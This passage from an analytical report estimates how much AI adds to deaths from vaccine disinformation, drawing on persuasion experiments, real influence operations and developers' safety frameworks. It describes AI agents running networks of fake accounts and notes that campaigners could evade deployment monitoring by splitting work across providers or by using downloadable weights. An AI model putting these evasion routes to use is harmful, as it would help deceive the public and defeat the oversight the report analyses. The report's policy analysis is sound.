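A test that scores only text can therefore show whether a model will use a tactic and whether a new version uses it more or less than the last one, but not which version would do more harm. A developer could remove half the appeals to fear and report an improvement, while the model persuaded just as many people with selectively chosen facts. Counting checkable claims might predict persuasion better, but a high count would not identify a harmful answer, because an honest doctor's explanation of a vaccine also contains many checkable claims.

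Akbulut and colleagues still consider the tactics worth measuring for their own sake, because they believe that trying to get around someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. This is a good argument for training models not to manipulate people, but it gives no reason to expect that a manipulative model would cause more people to miss vaccinations.

### How far the results carry over to vaccines

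Fictitious supplements are a poor substitute for vaccines because participants had never used the products, had no doctor who recommended them and had no friends who had taken them. Judging such a supplement is therefore more like judging a new vaccine, as in Loomba's experiment, than judging the measles vaccine. Results for established vaccines could also differ between countries, because Indian participants' outcomes differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons in the DeepMind experiments.

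All these studies also recruited people to give their attention. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. They had still agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaigner would first have to get people to talk to a chatbot.

A chatbot can be more persuasive than a post and still do less harm if few people talk to it. In an invented example, a campaigner shows 1,000 parents a post that lowers their intention to vaccinate by one percentage point, so ten fewer intend to vaccinate. If the campaigner instead invites the same 1,000 parents to chat, only 2% accept, and the conversation lowers their intention by ten points, then two fewer intend to vaccinate. That is a fifth of the harm, even though the chatbot is ten times as persuasive per person.

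The calculation changes if people already use the chatbot for health advice and its operator has secretly set it up to mislead them, because the audience then comes to the chatbot. Modi and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly one in six adults used AI chatbots for health information. The conversation experiments are the right evidence for this case, but they are less useful for the twenty posts about the measles vaccine in the opening example. The DeepMind team says its experiments do not cover AI as a tool for writing campaign material, and Hackenburg's 200-word messages are closer to that use.

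People who choose to talk to a chatbot may also differ from the average participant. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade but frequent users were harder to persuade, so it is unclear whether people who seek out a chatbot would respond more or less.

Evidence that AI conversations change what people do comes mainly from outside health. In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This is strong evidence that AI can change behavior as well as opinions, but giving a little money to a respected charity during the conversation is much easier than refusing a vaccine weeks later against a doctor's advice. None of these experiments measured vaccination, or intentions to get a vaccine after a model had argued against it. The next section covers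 closer evidence, from chatbots that try to raise vaccine confidence.

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests. In Hackenburg's 2025 results, ten times as much computing power was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion, so larger models alone should not make a dramatic difference, but changes in training could. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Effects in the 2026 experiments, which used a mix of older and newer models, were about 13 to 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the most persuasive model in 2025, although the issues and comparison groups differed. Compliance can change much faster than persuasiveness, in either direction, as Copilot and GPT-5.2 show, so developers have to retest it with every release.

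To test the twenty posts themselves, researchers could show them to one group of undecided parents, vaccine-sceptical posts written by people to a second group, and posts about something unrelated to a third. They could ask the parents about their vaccination intentions a few days later, and then correct every false claim. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the AI's writing was more harmful than what was already available. Detecting a two-point difference would again require about 7,300 parents in each group, roughly seven times as many as in DeepMind's health task.

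## Estimating how much AI adds to the existing harm

An analyst can estimate the harm AI adds by comparing what the same actor would achieve with and without it. AI could change a campaign's volume, cost, persuasiveness, targeting, reach and apparent credibility. Reach is the number of people who see the claim, while persuasiveness, targeting and credibility affect how far each person's intention falls. Volume and cost aren't inputs to the estimate of deaths, so changes in them matter only if they increase reach.

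### The same campaign with and without AI

How much a misinformation campaign gains from free AI writing depends on how much of its budget went to writing before. Suppose a supplement seller has $10,000 to turn people against a vaccine, and spends $1,000 on writing and $9,000 on advertising. If AI makes the writing free, the seller can spend the whole budget on advertising and reach about 11% more people. If writing had cost $5,000, the seller could reach twice as many people as before.

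AI may also attract people who would never have run a campaign without it. All the harm they cause is added harm, but newcomers usually start with no followers and little money for advertising.

The increase applies only to the existing harm caused by people who use AI in this way. Suppose they cause a tenth of it. If AI gives them 10% more exposure and a 20% larger effect per person exposed, they do 32% more harm, but total harm rises by only 3%. If AI doubles their exposure instead, and the effect per person is still 20% larger, total harm rises by 14%. These figures are invented, and no study has measured the real ones, but they show why most of the dispute about AI and misinformation is about exposure.

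### Whether a shortage of false claims ever limited the harm

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that AI will have little effect because producing more false claims increases consumption only if there is unmet demand for them. False claims are already free and plentiful, and most go unnoticed. Most of the consumption is by a small group of people who tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that demand matters more than supply. People also have limited attention, so a new false post mostly competes with older ones.

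Their argument about quality is similar. Anyone who wanted a convincing fake photograph could already make one with Photoshop, and most people rarely see false content, however good it is. AI can also improve reliable news. Because reliable content is so much more common, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to make the overall balance worse. This comparison is less useful for vaccines, because better articles on other subjects, such as the economy, don't offset more convincing misinformation about measles.

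They point out that the main cost of targeting is reaching people, which AI-written text does not make cheaper. Hackenburg later found that personalised arguments add only about 0.4 points of persuasion, which supports their doubts.

Polling by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, offers some support for the argument about supply. The share of American adults who had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism was 65% in June 2023 and 66% in May 2026. AI writing tools spread widely in those three years, but the claim did not reach noticeably more people. However, the share who had heard the claim that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles rose from 18% in March 2024 to 33% in April 2025, then stood at 29% in May 2026. Less familiar claims can still reach many new people. Measles was in the news in early 2025, which may explain the rise without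 AI.

Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, after the predicted flood of damaging AI content did not appear in the 2024 elections. They stress that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. In one experiment they cite, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

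Elections are a reasonable comparison for the measles vaccine but a worse one for a new vaccine, because people are still forming opinions about it. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They leave out chatbots that build relationships with people before misleading them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023.

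### What AI could change besides supply

The best-supported reply is that AI can hold a conversation with each person. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that conversations with AI shift political opinions and conspiracy beliefs, and persuade more than a single message does. The argument about limited attention is also weaker for chatbots because people seek them out. KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) found that the share of American adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29% in two years.

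Most of those people presumably use well-known chatbots, whose owners don't want them to argue against vaccines. Nobody has published a count of how many people use chatbots built to mislead them. The experiments are therefore evidence that AI has a larger effect per person, but not that it reaches more people.

AI-generated content in local languages could add to the harm where false claims are scarce. A speaker of a minority language may find few claims of any kind about a new vaccine, and few fact-checkers to correct the false ones. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that models can translate false stories and adapt them to local audiences, but this doesn't establish that anyone reads the results. Researchers could check by counting views of vaccine claims in several smaller languages before and after AI tools became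 good at those languages.

AI can also be used to invent doctors or impersonate real ones. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI influencers", accounts made up largely or entirely of AI-generated material, whose authoritative-sounding health messages reach millions of people. It also cites news reports about deepfakes of real doctors. Such fake experts could matter a great deal, because every vaccine scare that researchers have linked to a large fall in uptake had a source that many people trusted. But the evidence so far covers only the existence of these accounts and the size of their audiences, not their effect on health decisions. Some of the accounts sell supplements, and a person who wastes money on a supplement may still get vaccinated.

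*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, that provide indirect evidence on credibility. A misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they were told a human or an AI had written it. A warning about AI sources made people trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting its content did. Labelling a false health article as AI-written may therefore do little to reduce its influence. The experiments did not test how much a doctor's face and title add to credibility. Researchers could measure this by having a synthetic doctor and a synthetic shop assistant deliver the same script.

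The last reply is that AI agents could run whole campaigns. A group of agents could open accounts, write posts, answer critics and agree with each other, so that readers think many independent people have reached the same conclusion. This would save the labour of managing fake accounts, and it might increase reach if a platform's software counted the activity as real popularity. Most of the research on such campaigns that Wei and colleagues describe uses simulations, which can't show whether the campaigns would fool real readers or platforms.

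DeVerna and colleagues warn against treating missing evidence as reassurance. Only the AI company can see a conversation with its chatbot, people who see an AI-written post may never learn that AI wrote it, and social media companies have withdrawn much of the data that researchers used to measure exposure. These gaps are a good reason to leave the upper end of an estimate high, but they don't make a high figure more likely. DeVerna and colleagues also write that anti-vaccine content "measurably suppressed" vaccination during the pandemic, but the three studies they cite have serious weaknesses as evidence of cause: the correlation between tweets and hesitancy, the simulation with misinformed groups, and the tweet model whose estimate fell from 750,000 to 14,000.

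### What is known about deliberate campaigns

Misuse evaluations concern people who set out to deceive, but most evidence on harm concerns journalists, officials and sincere believers. The best-documented exception from the pandemic is a secret US military campaign, which Reuters revealed in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024).

The campaign began in spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and ended in mid-2021. It aimed to weaken China's influence in countries that were receiving Chinese aid. In the Philippines, fake accounts posing as Filipinos attacked Chinese masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first COVID-19 vaccine available there. One post in Tagalog read "COVID came from China and the VACCINE also came from China, don’t trust China!" In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts told Muslims that Chinese vaccines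 contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that matched former officials' descriptions of the Philippine operation. Together, the fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts, or how many deaths the posts may have caused by discouraging vaccination.

By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But this low uptake alone is almost no evidence of the campaign's effect, because it had other possible causes. The World Bank (2021) judged that the problem at that stage appeared to be a shortage of vaccine. Filipinos had also become wary of vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016, and many distrusted China because of the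 dispute over the South China Sea.

As a rough calculation, suppose the accounts had 50,000 real Filipino followers and 500,000 people saw the posts. If the share of those people who intended to get vaccinated fell by two percentage points, and half of those who changed their minds went on to miss a vaccination, the campaign would have caused 5,000 missed vaccinations. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than 0.1% of the gap between the 2.1 million people vaccinated and the government's target of 70 million. The estimate would be far too low if a trusted broadcaster or politician repeated the claims. It also leaves out any damage done when the campaign was exposed in 2024, which gave Filipinos a true story about foreign deception over vaccines, much as the CIA's scheme did in Pakistan.

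AI would probably have added little to this operation. The military already had staff and contractors who could post in Tagalog, Russian and Arabic. Its main contractor, General Dynamics IT, later won a $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence services, so the cost of writing was hardly an obstacle. The campaign's weaknesses were its small following and its poor disguise. In the summer of 2020, Facebook told the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily identified the accounts. Better agents might have hidden them for longer. AI would make a bigger difference to a group that couldn't afford contractors.

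AI developers have also published reports on influence operations they caught using their models. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five, and that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its services. The five operations focused on wars, elections and other political disputes. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake accounts and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

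The Anthropic case is evidence that AI can manage a campaign as well as write for it. But both reports measured activity and engagement, not what people came to believe or do. They also cover only operations that the companies detected on their own services, so a campaign using a downloaded model would not appear in them. Both reports predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

### Why the KFF poll does not show that chatbots spread vaccine myths

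People can also pick up false beliefs from AI when nobody intends to deceive them. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot told him. An analyst who counts accidental cases like this as misuse will overstate what malicious users achieve.

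A poll that KFF published in June 2026 is easy to misread in this way. KFF surveyed 2,480 American adults in May. Among those who use AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it "probably" or "definitely" true that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never use it. The gap was larger for social media, at 37% versus 16%. Both relationships remained statistically significant after KFF adjusted for factors such as age, race, education and party.

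Reverse causation could explain the gap, because the poll asked about AI use and beliefs at the same time and worried parents have more reason to consult a chatbot.

Other differences between the groups may also explain the gap. People without a trusted health care provider may turn to a chatbot for advice. According to KFF's news release, 39% of people without such a provider believed or leaned towards the autism claim, compared with 24% of those with one. KFF does not list having a trusted provider among the factors it adjusted for in its analysis of AI use. Frequent users of AI may also use social media often and may have found the claim there.

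The trend over time is also inconclusive. KFF found no notable change in belief in the autism claim from 2023 to 2026, while AI use grew quickly. But even if using AI raised belief by the full 15 points, a 12-point rise in the share of users would raise belief across the country by only 1.8 points (0.12 × 15). The poll could easily miss an effect that small, since its margin of error is three points.

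An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could pay half of a large group of volunteers to use a chatbot for all their health questions for three months and ask the rest to avoid it, then compare the two groups' beliefs about vaccines. Saving the conversations would let them check whether the chatbot had said anything false.

### Chatbots that encourage vaccination

AI can also reduce vaccine hesitancy, and a fair estimate has to subtract this benefit. Several randomised trials have measured the benefit, mostly for the HPV vaccine. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were or might be unvaccinated. Some talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, instructed to encourage vaccination. Others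 read official health information, also for at least three minutes, and a third group received neither.

Talking to the standard version of the chatbot raised vaccination intentions by 0.48 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing. Reading the official text raised them by 0.53, so the conversation had no advantage. A second version of the chatbot, which gave shorter and chattier replies, raised them by only 0.33.

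A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, had similar results. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. On a scale from 0 to 100, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, compared with an unrelated conversation. A CDC brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points, and the difference between the AI and the brochure could have been due to chance. Changes of more than 30 points were more common after the AI conversation. A fact-checking model rated 0.4% of the AI's 15,559 claims as medically inaccurate.

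In the trial that followed people up, neither version of Sehgal's chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions any longer after 45 days, while the official text still had a small one (0.17 standard deviations). No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the group that saw nothing. However, 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment, and the trial was too small to detect a modest rise in uptake.

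Parents were also more likely to abandon a conversation than a leaflet. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 people started the session but did not finish it, compared with nine in the reading group. A campaigner using a chatbot to spread doubt would probably lose people too, and would not be paying them to stay.

Two other trials did find more vaccination, but their chatbots seem to have worked mainly by helping people act. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents in 90 Chinese school classes access to a chatbot for two weeks and compared them with parents in 90 other classes. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughters vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were appointments, and only 17 girls (1.3%) in the chatbot group had been vaccinated,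 compared with one (0.1%) in the other group.

Parents' willingness to vaccinate and their confidence in the vaccine did not improve significantly more with the chatbot than without it. About 70% were already willing. The chatbot did make parents more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49%, compared with 18% without it), which may have led those who were already willing to book appointments.

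*Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect. Among 610 South Asian adults in Hong Kong, 68% of those given the chatbot had received a flu vaccine after three months, compared with 2% of those on a waiting list. This is weak evidence about AI models, because the chatbot followed a fixed script. It also helped people find and book appointments, sent reminders and let them contact trained research assistants. The same programme had no significant effect on COVID-19 vaccination (2.3% compared with 0.7%), even though confidence in both vaccines rose by about the same amount, so attitudes can evidently change with little change in behaviour.

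These results weaken the assumption that a hostile chatbot could prevent as many vaccinations as a helpful one can bring about. A helpful chatbot can give a willing parent the address of a clinic, but a hostile one has to change the parent's mind and keep it changed while the school and the family doctor send reminders.

Chatbots meant to help have sometimes done badly. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports trials with 2,045 people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Among people responsible for children in Hong Kong, 26% of chatbot users became less willing to accept vaccination, compared with 12% of non-users. In Singapore, 29% of users lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, compared with 10% of non-users. In Thailand, users were less likely than non-users to lose confidence in the vaccine's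 effectiveness, and a group of older people in Hong Kong showed no significant change. With so many groups and outcomes, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The benefit of AI, like the harm, needs to be compared with what would have happened without it. A parent who asks a chatbot about HPV instead of reading the CDC's brochure gains little, since the two work about equally well. For a parent who would otherwise have read nothing, intention to vaccinate may rise by several points, at least for a few weeks. The researchers in the recent trials told their models to promote vaccination, whereas an ordinary chatbot just answers the question. The trials therefore measure what a health service could achieve with AI, and the benefit from everyday use could be smaller.

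### The direction and evidence for each factor

There is strong evidence that AI makes false claims cheaper to write and that it can persuade people in conversation. The evidence is much weaker on whether a campaign reaches more people with AI than without it.

| Factor | Direction in which AI moves it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up | Strong for what models can produce, weak for any resulting rise in exposure |
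| Cost | Down | Strong for writing and translation, weak for the cost of reaching people |
| Persuasiveness in conversation | Up | Strong for political opinions and conspiracy beliefs, untested for refusing a vaccine |
| Persuasiveness of short posts | Possibly up | Weak |
| Targeting | Slightly up | Moderate, from political experiments in which personalisation added little |
| Reach | Unclear | Weak, because nobody has compared the same campaign with and without AI |
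| Credibility | Probably up | Weak, since synthetic doctors have large audiences but unknown effects on vaccination |
| Offsetting benefit from helpful chatbots | Reduces the net harm | Moderate for immediate intentions, weak for lasting effects and for uptake |

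## Deciding how much weight AI misuse evaluations should give to health disinformation

AI developers have to decide how much to test for health disinformation while it is still uncertain how much AI contributes to it. Their published safety policies differ on whether persuasion is one of the dangers that can delay a release.

### What developers and regulators do now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding which abilities of its models need testing and safeguards before release. An earlier version covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. The company now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

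- Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the ability closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

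Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet the criteria, but does not specify which ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company relies instead on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The political restrictions would not stop a supplement seller from writing posts against the measles vaccine.

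The European Union took the opposite approach in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A campaign against a vaccine would fit this definition, though it doesn't mention vaccines. For each risk, developers must define measurable levels of capability, test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.

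Two months later, Google DeepMind added a warning level for manipulation, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the level but still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the level if, over the course of interactions with people, it can substantially change what they believe and do in high-stakes situations, so that severe added harm can reasonably be expected. That wording fits a chatbot better than the twenty posts about the measles vaccine. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists manipulation among the risks the framework covers. Google DeepMind (2026) has since tested the same model in the experiments with supplements, finance and public policy described earlier.

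Other companies followed in 2026, apparently because of new laws. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added manipulation in February and cites the EU code and two US state laws as the reason for the update. Microsoft is still researching how to test for manipulation and how much risk to accept. Its early screening relies on benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, and none of these benchmarks measures persuasion.

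In May, OpenAI began to cover manipulation again, in a separate document for regulators called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before release. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

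Anthropic makes a similar division. The capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not persuasion. Its separate compliance framework includes harmful manipulation, according to a July 2026 summary by Anthropic, but the company's first description of that framework, in December 2025, did not. Manipulation is also not among the four catastrophic risks in the company's proposals to governments, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

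| Policy | Covers manipulation? | Published level that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | None yet |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | One, exploratory |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | None yet |

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore leave manipulation out of the policies that reflect their own priorities and include it in the ones they wrote to comply with the law. None of these policies gives an estimate of the deaths that health disinformation might cause.

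### Nine estimates and a threshold

The estimates of US COVID-19 deaths from February to August 2021 can substitute for the missing number. They are about 8 deaths from anti-vaccine tweets, 35 from flagged links on Facebook and 1,600 from all vaccine-sceptical links there. The table shows how many deaths AI would add if it raised each of these figures by 1%, 10% or 100%.

| Existing deaths | AI adds 1% | AI adds 10% | AI adds 100% |
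|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (anti-vaccine tweets) | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 35 (flagged links) | 0.35 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 1,600 (all vaccine-sceptical links) | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, none of the nine results reaches OpenAI's threshold, and eight are less than a tenth of it. OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths, so the largest result, 1,600 deaths, would reach the threshold if there were also one grave injury for every four deaths.

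However, the largest result, 1,600 deaths, is a poor estimate of the harm from misuse because it includes the effect of accurate news stories, which no misuse evaluation is meant to prevent. Doubling the total would also require malicious users to cause much more harm than they do now. If they cause a tenth of the existing harm, they would have to cause 11 times as much. The 35 deaths are closer to the effect of fabricated claims, although Facebook was suppressing those claims at the time.

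OpenAI's document for regulators has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Two of the nine results, 160 and 1,600, exceed 50. But the deaths must come from a single incident, and it is unclear whether thousands of separate decisions not to vaccinate would count as one.

### Assumptions that would carry a result over the threshold

A deadlier pandemic is the simplest way for AI to add more than 2,000 deaths. If the three million people in the Facebook estimate had stayed unvaccinated through the later waves, the baseline would be 13,900 deaths instead of 1,600, and AI would need to increase that by only 14%. A new disease could also kill a larger share of the people it infects. But fear of it would probably make people more willing to get vaccinated, so deaths might not rise in proportion.

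A trusted source could have a similar effect. Suppose a national broadcaster repeats an AI-written claim about a new vaccine, and uptake among America's roughly 260 million adults falls by two percentage points, which is within the range found in natural experiments on childhood vaccines. That would mean 5.2 million missed vaccinations and, at the 2021 death rate, about 2,800 deaths. AI would have caused these deaths only if the broadcaster would not otherwise have repeated that claim or a similar one.

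Adding up deaths over several years would still leave the total below 2,000. At 160 deaths a year, reaching 2,000 would take more than 12 years, and the COVID-19 death rate did not stay at its 2021 level for that long. US states counted 15 measles deaths in 2026. Even if all of them were attributed to AI, reaching 2,000 at that rate would take over 130 years.

Including other countries matters more. If the result of 160 deaths applied equally everywhere, it would take a combined population of about four billion to reach 2,000 deaths. Many of those people could not have been vaccinated in 2021 because their countries had too few doses. Measles is a greater concern. The World Health Organization estimates that it has recently killed roughly 100,000 people a year worldwide, most of them young children, so a 2% increase would be about 2,000 deaths. Many of these deaths are explained by lack of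 access to vaccines, and there is no estimate of how many are due to false claims. But an evaluation team that looked only at American deaths would miss the places where a small fall in vaccine uptake could kill the most people.

Moderate changes could also combine to raise the estimate from 160 deaths to 2,880, if the disease were twice as deadly, the audience three times as large and the period three times as long. The estimate could just as easily be too high. If headlines in a real feed have only a third of the effect measured by survey, it falls to 53 deaths.

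Whether such scenarios count depends on how a company treats probability. Suppose that AI raises the chance of the scare in the broadcaster example by one percentage point a year. The scare would cause 2,800 deaths if it happened, which makes the expected harm 28 deaths a year. Google DeepMind's warning level refers to expected harm, so 28 is the relevant number. OpenAI's criterion requires only a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm, and 2,800 deaths would meet it.

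The severity criterion therefore doesn't clearly rule out health disinformation. The requirement that a risk be net new doesn't either, because OpenAI includes outcomes that AI makes possible at a lower cost or for a new kind of actor. Measurability is a bigger obstacle. Testers can measure how far a chatbot shifts intentions, but they have no test for whether a broadcaster will repeat its claims. The last criterion is harder to apply, since deaths are irreversible but a parent who has delayed a child's vaccine can often still have the child vaccinated before the disease arrives.

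### Who should have to prove what

The disagreement over AI follows an older one about misinformation in general. In June 2024, *Nature* published two articles that reached very different conclusions. In one, Budak and colleagues argued that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group already motivated to look for it. They recommended focusing on the people with the highest exposure and doing more research outside the United States and western Europe.

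In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) disputed the view that concern about misinformation is exaggerated. They argued that false claims do serious damage, and used the claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen as a leading example. They also argued that countering misinformation is legitimate even when people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Their article is mainly about democracy, so it offers less direct evidence on vaccination.

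The two groups can agree on most of the facts, because exposure can be low on average and still cause serious harm in a few places. The harm depends largely on whether the heavily exposed people are committed refusers scattered among vaccinated neighbours or undecided parents in one close-knit community, which national averages don't show.

The EU code and OpenAI differ on what to do until better evidence arrives. The EU code refers to the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, so missing evidence is a reason to keep assessing manipulation. OpenAI tracks a risk only once it meets the company's criteria, so missing evidence can be a reason to leave manipulation out.

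A finding of "no significant effect" is evidence that the harm is small only if the study is precise enough to rule out a large effect. Suppose two studies of the same false claim each find that it lowers intentions by 0.1 points, which is not statistically significant. The larger study rules out any fall above 0.3 points, but the smaller one rules out only falls above 4.1. If ten million people see the claim, half the change in intention becomes behaviour and the 2021 death rate applies, the claim would cause at most about 8 deaths under the larger study's limit and about 110 under the smaller one's.

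By this standard, there is good evidence that personalising an argument adds little in political conversations, and that flagged links made up a tiny share of vaccine-link views on Facebook in early 2021. Researchers have barely measured AI's effect on a campaign's audience or on the persuasiveness of short posts, so an analyst should use wide ranges for those effects.

The strength of evidence required should also depend on how drastic the response is. A developer needs only weak evidence to justify a few days of testing, but much stronger evidence to withhold a model that millions of people would use, some of them for accurate health advice.

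### The case for a low weight

The central estimates of added deaths are small, and evaluators have limited time. Counting false vaccine articles leaves them less time to evaluate misuse involving biological weapons, which OpenAI warns could cause millions of deaths at the highest capability level it tracks. Campaigners also have many alternatives to any one company's model.

Heavy safeguards also have downsides. A filter that blocks arguments against vaccines may also block a worried parent's question about side effects. If a million parents asked, the filter wrongly refused 5% of them, and a helpful answer would have raised the share of those refused parents who intended to vaccinate by five percentage points, 2,500 fewer parents would intend to vaccinate. These figures are invented, and such gains may fade within weeks, but a developer that measures only how much disinformation a filter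 blocks would miss this loss.

The small estimates behind this case cover only one country and seven months in 2021. They describe human-written posts on two platforms, and the AI percentages are assumptions. A developer can reasonably use these figures to rank health disinformation below biological weapons, but not to conclude that the risk is negligible in the next pandemic.

### The case for a high weight

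One argument for a high weight is that many people will still be undecided about the next new vaccine, and an AI developer may have only weeks between the start of a pandemic and the first wave of false claims. The damage can also spread to other health care, as it did in Pakistan. Developers can use the same testing methods for fraud and elections, which spreads the cost.

Comparing expected deaths can make health disinformation look closer in importance to other dangers. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, less than the 160 in the middle of the bottom row of the table. This comparison is only as reliable as the two invented probabilities it uses. A million deaths in one year would also overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that 100 deaths a year for 10,000 years would not,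 and many people would therefore give the pandemic more weight than its average suggests.

But the possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to justify a high weight. Translation software or a video editor could also contribute to thousands of deaths if the disease were deadly enough and the audience large enough. Supporters of a high weight need to show that AI makes such an outcome noticeably more likely, and the evidence on reach does not yet show this. They have a better case for preparing tests that a developer can run quickly when a pandemic starts than for delaying every release in the meantime.

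### The case for monitoring use instead

Monitoring means looking for harm at the point where text becomes part of a campaign. A paragraph about vaccine side effects might be for a novel, a parent or a network of fake accounts, and testing a model before release can't show which. The company running the model may notice that one customer is writing for a hundred accounts. Campaigns also take time to build an audience, so investigators have a chance to stop them. Microsoft similarly argues that the risks of persuasion often depend on where and how people use a model.

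OpenAI accepts monitoring as a possible safeguard even for the dangers it tracks, if the monitoring catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. European regulators are also interested in monitoring. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement tests before release. The EU code already requires both the tests and the data.

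Monitoring fails for models that people can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't withdraw them or see how people use them, so the release decision is its last chance to act. Even with hosted models, a campaigner can split the work among several companies so that none of them sees the whole operation. Monitors who find a campaign usually know how much text it produced but not how many people it persuaded.

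Monitoring should therefore be the main safeguard for hosted models, with modest testing before release so that investigators know what to look for. Models with downloadable weights need more testing, but only the abilities that existing downloadable models lack should count against a release.

### Which outcome to test

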